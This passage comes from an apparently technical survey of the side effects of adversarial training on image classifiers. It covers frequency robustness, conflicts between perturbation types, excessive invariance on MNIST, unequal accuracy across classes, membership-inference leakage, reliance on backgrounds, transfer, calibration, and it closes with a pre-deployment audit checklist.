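Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting images into spatial frequencies. High frequencies carry fine detail, and low frequencies carry gradual changes across the image. Fog and contrast mostly alter the low frequencies, while noise has much more energy in the high ones. They propose that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on low frequencies. When they added noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained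 one. The adversarially trained network did much better on high-frequency noise.

This explanation is incomplete. Training on random noise with the same frequencies as fog lowered accuracy on the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, when under this explanation it should have raised it. More varied training images worked better. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, gave 94.6% accuracy on fog and 95.3% on contrast, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes. They used it in place of adversarial training, so the result doesn't show that combining the two would keep the benefits of both.

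### Perturbations of other kinds

Resisting one kind of adversarial perturbation can require features that another kind destroys. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this for the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, can use a budget of 2 to reverse the strong feature. The same budget shifts the average of 10,000 weak features by only 0.0002, when its mean is 0.03. An ℓ∞ attacker can make the weak features misleading but not the strong one.

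Every classifier for this task has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, so none can do better than one that always gives the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations.

On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training did not cause this harm. A network trained at 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of that size. The averages in the paper imply that it also had about 19% accuracy against an ℓ1 attack and 9% against rotations and shifts, compared with 0% and 5.9% for the standard network. The standard network's accuracy against these two attacks was already so low that even a real conflict between ℓ∞ robustness and the other two kinds could barely have reduced it.

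The conflict appears when one network must resist several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever of two attacks raised the loss more for each image. One such network had 61.1% accuracy against the worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, while networks trained on a single attack reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1. Another network had 65.7% accuracy against the worse of ℓ∞ perturbations and rotations, but only 56.0% when the attacker combined smaller versions of both. Training on several attacks is therefore only a partial remedy, and it takes more computation with each attack added.

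Gradient masking can make such tests misleading. On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network learned filters that output zero for any pixel value below the budget. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a blank pixel past that threshold, but PGD has no gradient to follow below it. The network looked robust to gradient attacks in these norms, but gradient-free attacks broke it. Training on all three norms led to the same masking and left only about 50% robust accuracy.

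### Changes that alter the true label

A sensitivity term rewards a classifier for keeping its prediction fixed under every perturbation within the budget. If one of those perturbations turns a 3 into a 5, the classifier should change its answer, but training discourages it from doing so. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this failure to change excessive invariance and test for it on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

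For each digit, the researchers searched the images of other classes, including slightly rotated and shifted copies, for a close match, and used it to build a perturbation within the budget. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered images, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21 of 100 images. At 0.4, it succeeded on 37 of 100, and 88% of the hand-made alterations succeeded.

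On the 21 images that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network predicted the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. Both networks matched human labels on 99% of unaltered digits, so lower clean accuracy can't explain the difference. The samples are small, but networks trained at larger budgets matched human labels less often, and even some trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

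Certification doesn't help. One network was proven to keep its correct predictions on 87% of test images under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but the predictions it guarantees include labels that the alterations have made wrong.

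Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, so ambiguous digits like these are rare in the test set. The dataset also contains features that predict the label without defining it, and a network can be very robust by relying on them. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and survives an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.4.

Randomly rotating and shifting the digits during training weakens these features. Robust networks trained this way matched human labels more often, but those trained at large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks With Deep Metric Learning*, added sensitivity to label-changing perturbations to the loss. A loss term built only on FGSM perturbations lowered accuracy on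 label-changing images from 85.7% to 82.5%. Adding a matching term for label-changing perturbations raised it to 87.8%, with clean accuracy still at 99.1%. These results are preliminary, cover only MNIST, and test ordinary robustness with only a one-step attack.

Photographs are harder to test because small changes to their content are difficult to generate automatically. Tramèr and colleagues cite an ImageNet perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain print. That is four times the usual ImageNet budget, so the effect on ImageNet is probably much smaller than on MNIST.

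### Unequal accuracy across classes

An average can also hide damage to particular classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared a standard ResNet-18 with one trained on PGD examples at 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences between classes.

| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, robust | Robust error, robust |
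|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The gap in clean error between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points, though elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower clean errors for cats. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that adversarial training widens such gaps, which already exist in standard networks.

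Errors on cats and on cars both roughly tripled. A general loss of accuracy that tripled errors in every class would give much the same result, so these numbers don't isolate an effect of the sensitivity term.

Xu and colleagues separate the two effects with a theorem about two classes, one more spread out than the other. In a one-dimensional version, the compact class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The most accurate threshold is −0.34, with errors of 4.8% and 12.1%. To resist an attacker who can shift each input by up to 0.5, training must place the threshold as if both means were 0.5 closer to zero, which moves it to −0.08. The compact class's clean error falls to 2.8% and the other's rises to 14.9%. The gap widens from 7.3 to 12.1 points, while the average error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%. Robust training can therefore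 favour the easier class even when average accuracy hardly changes.

With TRADES, raising the weight β from 1 to 6 increased the average clean error from 14.6% to 19.6% and the worst class's from 31.2% to 39.1%, but reduced the worst class's robust error from 84.7% to 77.6%. A developer could therefore make that class look better or worse served by reporting only its robust error or only its clean error.

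Xu and colleagues repeatedly measure each class's errors on validation images during training. If a class does much worse than average, they increase its training budget, the weight on its clean error, or both. Doing both reduced the worst class's clean error from 33.8% to 26.8% and its robust error from 82.7% to 69.5%, but raised the average clean error by 1.5 points. *GF-Score* (2026) later proposed a way to certify each class's robustness in a finished classifier without retraining it or running attacks.

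### Leakage of who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether an image was in the training set. A successful attack can reveal, for example, that a person was a patient at a particular hospital. In a simple version, the attacker guesses "yes" if the classifier's confidence in the true label exceeds a threshold. Random guessing is right half the time.

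In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran such attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks used the network's confidence on either the clean image or an adversarial version of it, and the last column gives the better of the two results.

| Training | Clean accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Correct guesses |
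|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| PGD on half the images | 87.8% | 75.9% | 43.2% | 67.2% |
| PGD on all images | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| TRADES | 88.0% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

The three robust networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, but the one with the largest gap between training and test robust accuracy leaks the most, so lower clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation. With a smaller budget of 2/255, clean accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, yet the attack was right 66.5% of the time.

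Song and colleagues attribute the leakage to memorisation. Robust training fits the whole neighbourhood of each training image, which gives individual images more influence on the network. When they retrained networks without a few chosen images, the robust network's confidence on those images changed more than the standard network's.

The leakage does not appear when a network can't fit its training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, three certified training methods reached only 75 to 90% accuracy on the training images, and the attacks did little better than chance. Reducing the gap in robust accuracy is a better remedy. On a dataset of faces, penalizing differences between the scores for clean and adversarial images raised robust test accuracy from 77.6% to 88.5% and lowered the attack's success rate from 68.8% to 63.1%, which was still higher than the 55.9% for the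 standard network.

The average understates the privacy risk for some people. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, an attack using several adversarial versions of each image was right 69% of the time for cars and 91% for cats. Cats were also the class with the worst accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Because the risk varies between images, *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) proposes a risk score for each training image.

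Current methods train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which should reduce memorisation of any one original image. But the diffusion model that generates the synthetic images learned from the same originals, so the privacy of the originals needs a separate test.

### Reliance on backgrounds

A classifier trained only to reduce label error can learn to rely on backgrounds, as in the earlier example of insects and leaves. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training increases this reliance. They compared 20 ImageNet networks, adversarially trained at five budgets in each of two norms, with standard networks of the same architectures.

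One test pastes each object onto a new background, taken either from an image of the same class or from a random image. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much the network depends on the background matching the object. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger drop than the standard networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. For a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5, the drop was 18.9% of its accuracy on same-class backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

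The robust networks have lower clean accuracy, and dividing by it partly corrects for this difference. On ImageNet images damaged by noise, blur and similar corruptions, robust and standard networks kept about the same share of their clean accuracy. These corruptions leave objects with their usual backgrounds. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions and places, the robust networks kept a smaller share than the standard ones. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so the background is not the only possible cause.

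The dual norm explains why ℓ2 training has the stronger effect. Suppose an object feature and a background feature always have the same value during training. A linear classifier can put a weight of 1 on the object, or 0.5 on each. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can shift the score by ε in the first case but only by about 0.71ε in the second, so ℓ2 robust training pushes the classifier to use both features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by up to ε, which shifts the score by at most ε in either case, so ℓ∞ training does not push the classifier to use both.

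That changes if the background feature varies more. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third has the same effect on the score, and the ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by only a third of ε. The classifier then does best by using only the background. This is consistent with the mixed results for ℓ∞ training.

Moayeri and colleagues cite work in which brief retraining on images without the misleading feature reduced a standard network's reliance on it, but they do not test a remedy themselves. In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) describe conflicts among robustness, fairness and privacy as incompatible demands for a model to stay stable under different changes. They recommend a more general approach, using knowledge of cause and effect to decide which changes a model should ignore. They tested it on simulated data, which doesn't show how well it works for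 photographs.

### Transfer to new tasks

Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and continue training it on a smaller dataset for another task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and standard networks as starting points for 12 classification tasks, as well as for finding objects in images and outlining them. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the standard ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet.

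Lower clean accuracy normally predicts worse transfer, so it can't explain this result and may be hiding part of the benefit. The training loss used only ImageNet labels, yet the features that survive perturbation evidently work at least as well on other images. The networks may still lose their robustness during further training, so a developer who needs robustness on the new task has to test for it there.

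### Gradients that people can interpret

For a standard network, the gradient with respect to the image and the perturbations that follow it look like noise, but for a robust network they often resemble parts of objects. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes attacks on a robust MNIST network that turn a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by erasing part of the loop.

In an experiment on photographs, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained networks to resist ℓ2 perturbations of up to 10, then attacked them with perturbations of up to 30. For comparison, two ImageNet images typically differ by about 130. The resulting images also changed what people reported seeing in a brief display, while random perturbations of the same size did not.

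This is compatible with the excessive invariance found on MNIST. A robust network often keeps its label when an image is altered in a way that makes people change theirs, even though people often agree with the label changes the network does make.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the gradients look meaningful because adversarial training moves them towards low frequencies, as some methods for visualising a network's features do deliberately. Developers use such gradients to look for the features behind a network's mistakes. If a gradient looks like an ear, they still need to cover or alter the ear in the image to test whether the network used it.

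### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among images that it labels with 80% confidence, about 80% of the labels should be correct. The evidence on how robust training affects calibration is mixed.

Robust networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, as the early FGSM experiments on MNIST and the margins measured by Bai and colleagues suggest.

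But TRADES with a large β can lower confidence on clean images that the network labels correctly, which may leave it underconfident. On attacked images, the risk is overconfidence. The original TRADES network at β = 6 was 28 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. To be calibrated on both, its average confidence would also have to fall by 28 points under attack, but the sensitivity term penalises such changes in the output.

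Temperature scaling, a common remedy for poor calibration, divides all scores by a number T before softmax. Developers choose T using validation images, and a T above 1 lowers confidence without changing the predicted label. One value can't correct a network that is underconfident on clean images and overconfident on attacked ones. Song and colleagues found that raising T reduces membership leakage, so a value chosen for privacy may worsen calibration.

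### An audit before deployment

The following procedure measures the side effects of a sensitivity term in a particular classifier.

1. **List what the application needs.** A reader of road signs needs accuracy in fog, at odd angles and on its worst class of sign. A classifier of medical scans may need calibrated probabilities, protection for the patients in its training data and accuracy at hospitals with different equipment. For each need, choose a test and the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results.
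2. **Measure everything on a matched standard model.** Use the same architecture, images and augmentation, and train several copies to see how much each score varies by chance. With 1,000 test images per class, an error rate of 35% has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the worst of ten classes will look somewhat worse than it is.
3. **Retest at several weights.** Train robust networks at, for example, β = 1, 3 and 6, and run all the tests on each. A property that worsens steadily as β rises is probably responding to the sensitivity term. If the training budget is still open, vary it separately, because leakage and excessive invariance both grew with the budget.
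4. **Allow for lower clean accuracy.** Compare each loss with the loss on clean images, both in points and as a share of the network's clean accuracy. For important properties, also train a weaker standard network, for instance a smaller one, until its clean accuracy matches the robust network's. Any remaining difference is better evidence of an effect of the sensitivity term.
5. **Check the gains as well.** Confirm apparent robustness to other norms with an attack that uses no gradients. For large budgets, ask people whether the altered images still deserve their original labels.
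6. **Report losses and gains together.** Give the standard and robust scores for every property on the list, including those that did not change, with the worst class or corruption next to each average. If a loss exceeds its limit, try a lower β or a remedy aimed at that property, then repeat all the tests, since the remedy can have side effects of its own.
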